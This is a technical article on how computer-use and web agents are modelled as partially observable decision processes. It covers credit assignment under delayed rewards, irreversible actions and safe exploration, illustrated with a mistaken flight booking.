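# Irreversible actions, partial observability and delayed rewards in computer-use and web agents

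## How an agent's task is modelled, and where the three difficulties enter

A computer-use agent is a language-model system that operates software through clicks, keystrokes, typed commands or browser actions. A web agent is a computer-use agent that works only in a browser. A user gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language. The agent then receives a screenshot or the text of a page, picks an action, and repeats these two steps until it stops or runs out of steps. The sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is a trajectory, also called a run or a rollout. The agent sees only part of the system it is changing, takes some actions it cannot undo, and often gets no feedback until the run is over.

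Suppose an agent is told to book a particular flight on an airline's website. In the date field's calendar, it clicks the right day in the wrong month. The results page loads normally and lists plausible flights, and the agent picks one. The checkout page shows the route, the passenger and the total, but the travel dates are inside a closed panel. The agent pays for a non-refundable fare, sees a confirmation page and reports that it has finished. The mistake is discovered only when a grader compares the booking with the instruction. By then the payment can't be refunded, and the misclick is far back in the run, among many correct steps.

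Errors like this were common in the failures that Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied in *CUA-Recovery*. They annotated 619 failed runs by six agents on long desktop workflows and traced each to its root cause, the earliest wrong action that the agent never undid and before which the task was still solvable. Of the annotated errors, 78.1% surfaced three or more steps after the root cause, with a median of 17 steps. In one example similar to the flight booking, an agent chose records from the wrong year. The long delay is partly a product of how the researchers built the tasks. They chained smaller tasks so that the output of one fed the next, and kept chains in which a corrupted value tended to show up downstream. They also ran the workflows on a desktop they could restore and replay. The 17-step median may therefore not carry over to everyday computer use.

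### The pieces of the model

Researchers usually model a computer-use or web agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the framework for discrete states in 1965. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) applied techniques from operations research to choosing the best actions in a POMDP. A POMDP consists of states, actions, observations, a transition rule, an observation rule and a reward, written $(S, A, O, T, \Omega, R)$. Papers on agents vary the letters and occasionally omit a component.

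The state $s_t$ is everything that determines what happens next. On the airline's site, it includes the page in the browser, the itinerary on the server, the seats still on sale, the fare rules and the credit left on the card. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next. For example, if the server has the wrong month stored, it will issue a ticket for that month regardless of how the error occurred.

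*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) divides a website's state into temporary and persistent parts. Temporary state belongs to the open page and includes the scroll position, an open menu or a ticked box on an unsubmitted form. Persistent state outlives the page and includes server records, cookies and other data in the browser's storage. Reloading the page typically clears only the temporary part. In the flight example, the wrong month is at first a value in a form field, which is temporary, and it becomes a server record at the latest when the agent books. Persistent state can also carry over from one run to another. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains web agents on copies of websites, gives every run its own browser session so that cookies do not leak between runs. Tasks that write to the site also need separate copies of the site, because otherwise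 one run's booking could take another run's seat.

An action $a_t$ is anything the software around the model accepts from it, such as a click, a keystroke, a jump to a web address, a shell command or a declaration that the task is finished. Some actions are useful only for the information they reveal. For example, opening the panel at checkout shows the travel dates without changing the booking.

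The observation $o_t$ is the part of the state that the agent receives, and the rule $\Omega$ maps the state to that observation. On a website, the observation may be a screenshot, the page's underlying markup, or the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers. The agent in *HybridCUA* (2026) also receives the text output of its last command. These views leave out most of what the server holds, so two different states can produce the same observation. For example, a checkout looks the same whether the month behind the closed panel is right or wrong. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hidden configuration file that changes while the screenshot stays the same. Because comparing screenshots cannot settle whether two such states are equal, they treat them as equal only if the same later actions lead to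 the same results from both.

The transition rule $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state, and test environments differ most from live sites in this rule. Hu and colleagues treat their desktop's transitions as deterministic once they have switched off automatic updates and notification services. They can therefore rebuild any moment of a run by replay, which means resetting the desktop to its saved starting state and repeating the recorded actions from there. A snapshot instead saves a whole machine state, which can be restored without repeating any actions. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, also treat their self-hosted websites as deterministic, whereas Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, give the randomness of web interactions as one reason for using a POMDP. On a live airline site, fares change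 and other customers buy seats, so the same clicks an hour later may lead to a different state, and an outside researcher cannot restore the airline's database to its earlier state.

The last element is the reward $R$, a number that measures success. Most of this literature uses a single 0 or 1 at the end of the run. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) assigns it when the agent stops or reaches the step limit. In *ProgAgent* (2026), a program computes it from the final state, including databases, files and the record of the interaction. Websites don't supply a reward. The airline's confirmation page looks the same whichever month the agent booked, so someone has to add a grader that checks the booking against what the user wanted.

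### Value, Q, advantage, and the need for history

To say how good a single step was, one needs a quantity that looks ahead to the end of the run. Let $G$ be the total reward from the current step onwards. (Many papers multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one; with a single final reward and no discount, $G$ is just the final grade.) Let $\pi$ be the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. Then

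$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid s_t = s,\ \pi\,\right]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi \text{ afterwards}\,\right]$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$V$ is the value of a state, $Q$ is the value of taking a given action in that state, and $A$, the advantage, is how much better that action is than the policy's average action there. If the final grade is 0 or 1, $V$ is the chance of success from that state.

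The superscript $\pi$ indicates that the harm done by a step depends on the policy that continues from it. An agent that always opens the itinerary panel before paying has a fair chance of rescuing the booking after the misclick, and an agent that never opens it has almost none, so the same misclick does different amounts of harm to the two agents. Advantage always averages to zero over the policy's own choices, so a step that the agent gets right every time has an advantage of about zero, even if the task would be impossible without it.

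All three definitions take the state as given, and the agent does not have the state. At checkout it faces the same screenshot whether the month is right or wrong, so a policy that reads only the current screen has to behave identically in both cases. What separates the two cases is the past: the results page that loaded after the misclick had the wrong month printed on it. For this reason the policy has to act on the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, and the value it can work with is an average over the states that the history leaves open:

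$$V^{\pi}(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, V^{\pi}(s,h)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s,h)$ is the expected reward when the true state is $s$ and the agent carries the history $h$. If nothing in the history hints at a mistake, $V^{\pi}(h)$ at checkout may be high, because most bookings that look like this one turn out well. But if the server has recorded the wrong date and the agent is about to pay without checking it, $V^{\pi}(s,h)$ is zero. Both values are correct, but only $V^{\pi}(s,h)$ takes the server's record into account. Anyone who scores steps from screenshots can at best recover $V^{\pi}(h)$, which is an average over the possible true states given the history.

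In practice agents rarely act on the whole history either, because page text and screenshots soon exceed the input a model can handle. Hu and colleagues keep the 20 most recent screenshots. Ishmam and Marino keep the latest page and the model's own earlier responses. Savadikar and colleagues have the model write a short memory entry at every step and carry only those entries forward. The model writes each entry after choosing its action but before the result comes back, so the entry for the calendar step would record the date the agent meant to choose. The memory would include the wrong month only if the model recorded it in a later entry.

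### What an agent can and cannot undo

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines three kinds of action that change the world outside the agent. An action is reversible if another action can restore the world exactly to its previous state. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but a further action can bring the world to an acceptable state, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email or paying a fee to cancel a ticket. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive, as with a settled payment. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinctions for work in graphical interfaces, with examples ranging from a checkbox on an unsubmitted form to a completed financial settlement.

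Under these definitions, an action's classification depends heavily on circumstances, as with an airline's "pay" button. Zhai and colleagues count a booked ticket as compensable and a settled payment as irreversible, but one click produces both. If the fare is refundable, the click is compensable, provided that the agent has the authority to request a refund and the user would accept the result. The user might well reject it if the flight they meant to book had sold out in the meantime. Strictly speaking, compensable actions are also irreversible, since the earlier state and its outside effects never fully return. The separate category is still useful for identifying cases in which the loss can be offset.

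How reversible an action is depends on who holds a backup and who has already seen the change. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) builds a five-level scheme on this idea and sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If a deleted booking is still in the airline's nightly backup, the airline's database administrator can reverse the deletion but the agent cannot. An email to a client fails the last condition as soon as the client reads it, even if the sender keeps a copy.

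Restoring a saved copy can also erase other people's later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on small synthetic files, it did so in all eight cases that contained later edits, returning the file exactly to its starting state.

A write can also destroy the information needed to undo it. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore splits each tool into three parts: one saves that information beforehand, one makes the change, and one can reverse it. For a command that deletes a database, the first part copies the structure and rows. *CoAgent* has no reverse step for payments and external email, and it holds those calls until the other agents whose work comes first have committed that work.

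Dihan and colleagues use a cruder test, classifying actions that change temporary state as safe and those that change persistent state as destructive. The test is easy to apply and is probably a sensible default for an agent that cannot inspect the server, but it can classify reversible actions as destructive and irreversible ones as safe. Adding a bag to a booking and removing it before payment writes to the server twice but may leave no lasting change. Closing a tab changes only temporary state, but when Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that held unsaved text in a rich-text editor, none of the recovery routes they tried restored the text.

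An irreversible action is not necessarily harmful. Paying for the right flight is irreversible, and it is what the user asked for. But if the budget covers only one ticket, paying for the wrong flight leads to a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer complete the task.

### Scoring whole runs and single steps

An outcome reward is a score for a finished run. Where researchers control the site, fixed rules can compute it. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino report that their rules agreed with a language-model judge on 99.87% of the demonstration runs they checked. On a live site, nobody outside the company can query the database, so a model often grades the run. A model trained to do this is called an outcome reward model. When a model grades the run, the final 0 or 1 is an estimate, and its error is not small. Shen and colleagues test their agent partly on Online-Mind2Web, a set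 of 300 tasks on real websites, and report that the benchmark's automatic judge agrees with people 85% of the time.

A process reward model scores individual steps. It typically takes the instruction, the history so far and one action, and returns a number for that action. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes such models as one of the field's main responses to the recurring problem that a single pass-or-fail signal becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Depending on the model, the number might estimate $Q$, the advantage, or only whether the step looks sensible to a reader of the transcript. These can differ, as in the flight example, where pressing "pay" looks entirely sensible. A process reward model that receives the same screenshots as the agent also lacks access to the same hidden state. Chen and colleagues also worry that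 if the step scores used for training and testing rest on the same assumptions about progress, they may share errors that nobody will notice.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a training method that uses outcome rewards and needs no step scores. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times (here $G$ is the size of the group, not the total reward), and run $g$ ends with reward $R_g$. In the version that Savadikar and colleagues use, the run's advantage is

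$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G) + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every step of run $g$ receives this same $A_g$, and training makes the actions of above-average runs more likely and those of below-average runs less likely. If one run out of four succeeds, each of its steps gets about +1.73 and each step of the three failures gets about −0.58 (taking the population standard deviation). If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the agent nothing. GRPO borrows the word "advantage" rather loosely. The group mean estimates the agent's chance of success at the start of the task, so a step late in the run is compared with the starting point and not with the situation the agent was in when it took the step. In the failed flight booking, the misclick in the calendar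 and the correct spelling of the passenger's name receive exactly the same penalty.

### What becomes hard

Valuing a step means estimating $Q$ or $A$ for it. Hidden state makes this difficult because the misclick and the payment both look harmless on screen. The late reward adds to the difficulty because the estimate depends on everything the agent will do afterwards. Assigning credit means working out how much each step contributed to a known failure. If the site can be reset, the direct method is to go back to the calendar, click the right month, let the agent continue and compare the grades, repeating the test several times if the agent's behaviour varies.

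Exploring safely is the problem of trying unfamiliar actions to learn what they do without reaching a dead end or harming anyone outside the task. On a practice copy of the airline's site, an agent can press a button to find out whether it charges the card, and the researchers then restore the copy. On the live site, the agent would have to recognise a button that charges the card before pressing it, and the page may not show what the click will commit the user to.

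## Theory of credit assignment with late rewards and hidden state

### One grade for every step

An agent's policy is a language model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability it gives to action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$. Policy-gradient training adjusts $\theta$ so that actions from good runs become more likely. With a single reward $R$ at the end of a run of $T$ steps, the gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

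$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction that makes $a_t$ more likely. The update follows this direction when $R - b$ is positive and reverses it when $R - b$ is negative, with a step proportional to the size of $R - b$. The baseline $b$ is a reference score, such as the average reward. Subtracting $b$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the action, because the action probabilities sum to one and the gradient term therefore averages to zero over the policy's actions.

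Every step of the run gets the same weight, $R - b$, which is correct for each step when averaged over enough runs. Among all the runs that reach history $h_t$ and then take action $a_t$, the average of $R$ is $Q(h_t, a_t)$, so with $b = V(h_t)$ the average weight is exactly the advantage. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the gradient in that form in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The weight from any one run is noisy because $R$ also reflects everything else that happened in that run.

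GRPO subtracts a baseline, the group's mean reward, from each run's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an agent attempts the flight booking eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433, the same as for one success in four, so each step of the two successful runs again gets +1.73 and each step of the six failed runs −0.58. Rarer successes get more weight. With one success in eight, the figures are +2.65 and −0.38. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, omits the division from GRPO, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 for two successes in eight. The division rescales the values for the whole group but does not distinguish between steps within a run.

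Now suppose that all eight runs spell the passenger's name correctly. The six failures push that step down and the two successes push it up. If the eight histories are otherwise the same, the pushes cancel exactly, since $2 \times 1.73 = 6 \times 0.58$. But the pushes may not cancel for a step that only some runs contain. If a harmless scroll happens to occur in one success and five failures, its total is $1.73 - 5 \times 0.58$, or about −1.15, and training makes scrolling less likely. Another group of eight may make it more likely. In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) likewise criticise GRPO because it can penalise useful actions alongside the mistakes.

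The group mean is also a poor baseline for late steps, as Tan and colleagues point out. Suppose the agent succeeds 25% of the time from the start but has reached a correctly filled checkout page, from which it succeeds 90% of the time. If it then fails, the steps after that point lowered its expected reward by 0.9, but GRPO gives them an advantage of only −0.25 (before dividing by the group's standard deviation). If it succeeds, those steps raised its expected reward by only 0.1 but receive an advantage of 0.75.

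Zhang writes in his survey that no universal multiplier describes how much worse this gets with longer runs, because the noise depends on the baseline, on which runs the agent produces and on how the gradients of different steps vary together. That is a safer claim than his earlier estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse for 100 turns than for one, which could overstate the effect. A grade of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, however long the run, so longer runs don't make the grade itself noisier, but they do increase the number of steps that share it.

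### What it costs to measure one step

The direct alternative, on a site that can be reset, is to measure $Q$ by rerunning the task from the step in question many times. Suppose two actions lead to success rates ten percentage points apart, one a little above 50% and the other a little below. Each finished run is close to a coin toss, with a variance of about 0.25. With $n$ runs per action, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

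$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

The ten-point gap equals two standard errors when $n$ is 200 for each action. But with 200 runs per action, the measured gap would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that to four times in five requires nearly 400 runs per action.

Comparing two actions at each of 30 steps takes $2 \times 30 \times 200 = 12{,}000$ runs. Most start partway through the task, but they still add up to about 186,000 actions. At five seconds an action, that is nearly eleven days of machine time for one task, whereas the GRPO group of eight takes at most 240 actions. The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. A 20-point gap requires only about 50 runs per action, while a one-point gap requires about 20,000.

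A researcher who knew which steps mattered could skip the rest. Zhang suggests that a few decisions probably account for much of the difference between success and failure, but that they can often be identified only after the run ends. All of this also requires a practice copy of the airline's site that can return to the same moment 12,000 times.

### Learning values across a long delay

A less demanding approach is to learn a table or network that predicts the value of each step, and to reuse what it learns across runs. Such methods often discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Over 100 steps, $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ and $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ a success at step 100 adds almost nothing to the value of step 0. Hu and colleagues found a median gap of 17 steps between root cause and visible error. Over that gap, a reward keeps 84% of its value with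 $\gamma = 0.99$ and 42% with $\gamma = 0.95$.

Discounting also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose opening the itinerary panel takes one extra step and raises the chance of a correct booking from 90% to 94%. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent does better to skip this check, because $0.95 \times 0.94 = 0.893$ is less than 0.90. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the check is worthwhile, because $0.99 \times 0.94 = 0.931$. A discount factor that leads the agent to skip the check seems a poor choice for a task that ends in a non-refundable payment.

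There are two classical ways to estimate the values. Monte Carlo methods wait for the end of the run and average the final rewards that followed each action. Temporal-difference (TD) methods update after every step, moving the estimate for that step a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the estimate for the next one:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

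Learning one estimate from another like this is called bootstrapping. It reduces the noise because the agent can average over possible endings without experiencing them all. It also introduces bias, since the next estimate may be wrong, and usually is early in training.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that a late reward makes both problems worse in tasks with fully observed states. With TD, the effect of the reward moves back one step per run. If all estimates start at zero and $\alpha = 0.1$, the first action of a 30-step task gets its first update in the thirtieth run, and the update is $0.1^{30}$ of the reward. A common fix is to use eligibility traces, which pass each reward back over many steps at once but shrink it by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, about 4% of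 the reward is left after 30 steps.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that TD needs exponentially many updates to correct its bias, but their proof covers the size of the first update and the decay of the traces, and later runs add to that first update. If the agent repeats the same 30 steps and always earns the same reward, the estimate for the first action reaches half its true value after about 300 runs, which is slow but not exponential. Their argument concerns agents whose routes vary at random, where information about the reward has to propagate back along many paths.

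For Monte Carlo estimates the issue is variance. Without discounting, the variance of the return from a state and action obeys a recursion much like the one for values:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}[\,r \mid s,a\,] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(s',a') \mid s,a\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left[Q(s',a') \mid s,a\right]$$

The first term comes from randomness in the immediate reward, the last from randomness in the next state, and the middle term passes back the randomness from all later steps. A payment server that times out at random adds noise to the estimates for every earlier step, including the calendar and the passenger form. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the number of earlier states affected at first grows exponentially with the delay. If each state had three possible predecessors and their paths never met, one random event would affect 59,049 states ten steps back. Once nearly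 every reachable state is affected, the growth becomes linear.

Hidden state is a bigger problem for TD than for Monte Carlo. Suppose the agent clicks the right month 80% of the time and then books correctly half the time, while a click on the wrong month always ends in failure. The true values of the two clicks are 0.5 and 0, and the agent's overall success rate is 0.4. If the next screen looks the same after either click and the agent stores one value per screen, that screen gets the value 0.4. TD then assigns 0.4 to both clicks. More runs don't help, because both cases share that one value. Monte Carlo averages the final grades that follow each click, so with enough runs it gets both values right.

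*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes a small test in which an agent made one choice, passed through states that looked identical, and received a reward or a penalty at the end. An agent that bootstrapped within the identical-looking states could not learn a good estimate. Full Monte Carlo returns worked, but they got worse as the researchers added random rewards along the way. The agent can restart this task freely, which makes it easy to average returns over many episodes.

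### Two classical remedies

RUDDER's remedy is to move the reward to the steps that earned it. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory along a sequence, reads a finished run and predicts the final reward after every step. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its reward. In the ideal case, the redistributed reward for a step has the expected value

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

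There is no future reward left to predict beyond the current step, so averaging immediate rewards is enough to estimate a value. In the flight example, the prediction is 0.4 before the calendar. Clicking the right month raises it to 0.5 and gives a reward of +0.1, while clicking the wrong month lowers it to 0 and gives a reward of −0.4.

The redistributed rewards of a run have to add up to its original reward, and a correction at the end makes up any difference. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that under this condition the best policies stay the same even if the predictions are poor, although poor predictions make learning slower.

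The proofs assume fully observed states, but a network that reads screenshots doesn't observe the full state. Its prediction can fall only once it has evidence of the mistake, so RUDDER can assign the loss to the step that revealed the mistake instead of the step that caused it. If the recorded click doesn't show the month but the results page does, the loss would be assigned to the step that opened the results page. If no screen ever shows the month, the prediction would stay high until the grade arrives, and the whole loss would be assigned to the correction at the end.

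Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three artificial tasks with adjustable delays. In one, an agent earned small immediate rewards for running away from a bomb and a larger but delayed and uncertain reward for defusing it first. RUDDER learned faster than Monte Carlo, TD and the other methods they compared on every task, and its lead grew with the delay. The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. Adding RUDDER to a standard training method gave a higher final score on 29 games, while the standard method alone scored higher on 23. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. The gains were larger on four games that the researchers had picked for their delayed rewards. They also warn that the network struggles with very long sequences and can introduce spurious rewards.

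Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome and works backwards. Harutyunyan and colleagues compare the probability of an action given how things turned out with its probability beforehand. In the version that conditions on the final reward,

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R \cdot \frac{P(a \mid s, R)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right]$$

where the average runs over all the policy's runs from $s$, including those that began with a different action. The ratio is 1 if the outcome carries no information about the action, above 1 if the action made the outcome more likely, and below 1 if it made it less likely.

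In the calendar example, every successful run contains a click on the right month, so $P(\text{right} \mid s, R = 1) = 1$. The ratio is $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and the value is $1.25 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. For the wrong month, both the ratio and the value are 0. A harmless scroll that is equally common in successes and failures has a ratio of 1 and an advantage of 0. One successful run thus provides information about both clicks, whereas plain Monte Carlo would use it only for the click the agent made.

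The ratio can also condition on a later state, but it then works badly when state is hidden. If the confirmation screen looks the same after either month and runs of both kinds reach it equally often, $P(\text{right} \mid s, \text{screen})$ is still 0.8, so the ratio is 1 and the misclick gets no blame. Harutyunyan and colleagues saw this in a one-choice task when they hid which state the choice had led to. The version that conditioned on states stopped helping, while the one that conditioned on rewards still beat ordinary policy gradients. But in the task with the identical-looking stretch, the version that used states was the most robust to random rewards, and the one that used rewards did about as well as the baseline.

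The probability $P(a \mid s, R)$ also has to be learned from the same limited runs. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a model predicts the action from the state and outcome, but *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning it efficiently from little data as an open question. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a later variant that uses hindsight to build less noisy baselines. For language-model agents, Tan and colleagues have the model rescore its own actions after it is given the outcome, and Chakrabarti and Indurthi combine such scores with comparisons between runs that reached the same observation.

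### When the data can identify a step's effect

So far the difficulty has been mostly noise, which more runs can reduce. Zhang asks a different question: would unlimited data settle what a step contributed? He defines the effect of a step as a difference between two continuations from the same point,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(\text{take } a) - R(\text{take } a') \;\middle|\; \text{same state before the step},\ a' \sim q,\ \rho\,\right]$$

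Here $q$ is the rule for choosing the alternative action $a'$, and $\rho$ covers everything downstream: the continuing policy, the step limit, the grader and the sources of chance. If $q$ and the continuing policy are both the agent's own policy, $\Delta$ is the advantage. Other choices define other quantities, so the effect of the misclick depends on which $q$ and $\rho$ are used.

Zhang's first proposition is that the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$ if the researcher restores the same state before each alternative and the two branches share everything in $\rho$. The branches may share their random numbers or draw new ones, which affects the noise but not the quantity estimated. The actions also have to mean the same thing in both branches, and the tested states and actions have to come from the distribution that the researcher claims to study. An unbiased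 estimate can still be imprecise, so the 200 runs per action are still needed.

The requirement of "the same state" is hard to meet. Zhang separates three operations that people loosely call replay: feeding the earlier text back into the model, resuming the model's exact internal state (including its cached computations and random-number generator), and restoring the outside environment. Feeding back the text doesn't restore a database, and a snapshot of the agent's own machine doesn't restore the airline's server. Zhang recommends repeating branches that should be identical and measuring how much they differ, since an effect smaller than that difference may be an artefact of the replay.

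The second proposition concerns logs alone, with no restored states. A hidden fair coin $Z$ comes up 0 or 1. The recorded text is the same either way. The agent's action always equals the coin, $A = Z$, and every run succeeds. To make this concrete, suppose the airline serves two versions of its checkout page at random, and the agent sees in a screenshot which button fits, but the log keeps only text that both versions share. The log then holds equal numbers of runs with action 0 and action 1, all successful. Two different worlds could have produced it:

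| Coin | Action taken | Reward | The other action, first world | The other action, second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z = 0$ | 0 | 1 | action 1 would succeed | action 1 would fail |
| $Z = 1$ | 1 | 1 | action 0 would fail | action 0 would succeed |

In the first world, action 1 always works and action 0 works half the time, so choosing action 1 over action 0 raises the success rate by 1/2. In the second world, the same choice lowers it by 1/2. The two worlds produce identical logs, so no method that uses only the text, actions and rewards can distinguish a helpful action from a harmful one, however many runs are logged.

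Logging more does not always solve the problem. In this example, adding $Z$ to the log would not help, because the agent never took action 1 when the coin was 0, or action 0 when it was 1. Zhang names two conditions for learning effects from logs. Within each recorded situation, the choice of action must be unrelated to how well each action would have worked (exchangeability), and every action being compared must sometimes occur (positivity). Logging $Z$ satisfies exchangeability but not positivity. If the agent had matched the coin only 90% of the time, logging $Z$ would be enough. Without $Z$, a plain comparison of success rates in that log would give an effect of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

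Randomising the action distinguishes the two worlds without any record of $Z$. If the agent picks a button by its own coin toss, action 0 fails half the time in the first world and never in the second. A language-model agent that samples its actions already does something like this. As long as the log contains everything the model received, its choice between two actions is random given the log and can't depend on hidden state. The proposition is therefore a problem mainly for logs that leave out part of what the agent saw, such as text transcripts of runs that used screenshots, and recordings of people, who notice things that no log captures. It is also a problem for steps where the agent almost always takes the same action, since there is then little or no data on the alternative.

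Randomising identifies only the average effect over the hidden states, $Q(h,a)$, not the effect in the state the agent was in. In the first world the average effect is 1/2, although the choice made no difference in any run where the coin was 0. On a live site, picking the payment button at random also costs money.

In assigning credit to a step, Zhang distinguishes an agent that had the information and chose badly, an agent that lacked the information and had no way to get it, and an agent that rightly spent a step looking for it. Paying for the flight after a results page showed the wrong month is an example of the first case. Paying when no available screen would have shown the month is an example of the second, and is bad luck rather than a mistake, although the grade is 0 in both cases. Only 10 of the 42 methods that Zhang audited in full explicitly address partial observability. He also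 treats scores from critics, process reward models and language-model judges as predictions rather than measured effects, unless someone has checked them against restored runs or similar evidence.

### Planning when the state is hidden

Suppose instead that the agent knew every transition and observation rule of the site. It would have no credit to assign and could in principle compute the best action. This is manageable when states are fully observed. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) notes that the computation takes on the order of $K^4$ operations if the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most $K$. When states are hidden, the best action may depend on the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. A 30-step task with three possible actions and three possible observations per step has about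 $4 \times 10^{28}$ possible histories.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, so few researchers expect a fast general method to exist. The result holds even if the observations contain no randomness. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) points out that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the 1987 proof shows hardness for nearly optimal policies only when the allowed error is exponentially small. Later work extended the hardness result to larger errors.

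*Open Problem* (2016) reports that finding the best policy among those that ignore the history and read only the current observation is still NP-hard. Such a policy would also fail at the checkout page. Learning from experience doesn't avoid the difficulty in general. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) reports that learning an unknown POMDP is hard in the worst case, both in the number of runs needed and in computing time.

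These results describe the worst case, and real websites, such as an airline's, are not designed to be worst cases. More recent work studies conditions that make planning easier. One is that different hidden states produce noticeably different observations. Another, called decodability, is that a short stretch of recent history is enough to determine the current state. Under such conditions, planning can take quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of $K$ but much more slowly than exponential time.

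The flight booking fails the first condition at checkout, where two different states produce the same screen. It can still meet the second because the results page showed the month, but this helps only if the agent keeps enough history. An agent that keeps the 20 most recent screenshots, as in Hu and colleagues' setup, still has the month at payment only if it pays within 20 screens of the results page.

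## Theory of irreversible actions and exploration

### Why exploration guarantees assume a way back

Exploration algorithms systematically try unfamiliar actions, such as pressing a new button, to learn what they do. Most of the guarantees for these algorithms assume that the agent can always get back to where it was. A Markov decision process (the fully observed counterpart of a POMDP) is ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe this as a world in which any mistake can eventually be forgiven. They complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in practice.

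The assumption matters for an algorithm such as R-MAX, which plans as if every action it has not tried often enough would earn the largest possible reward. The agent therefore heads for whatever it knows least about. If an action turns out badly, the agent records the result and tries something else, losing only the steps it takes to return. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* points out that in an ergodic process with $N$ states, any state can be reached from any other in at most $N-1$ transitions.

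Suppose instead that an agent must choose between two buttons, A and B. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a trap, a state that gives 0. The agent can never leave either state, and it doesn't know which button leads to the trap. If it presses A with probability $p$, its expected loss over $T$ steps, compared with the best choice, is $pT$ if A leads to the trap and $(1-p)T$ if B does. At least one of these losses is $T/2$ or more, whatever $p$ is. If the agent could go back, it could press A, look at the reward and switch if necessary, losing perhaps two steps however large $T$ is. An outside reset helps in a similar way, because the agent may waste one run but can press the right button in every later one.

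Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The loss is called regret, and the usual guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists this guarantee as impossible in general environments but possible if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

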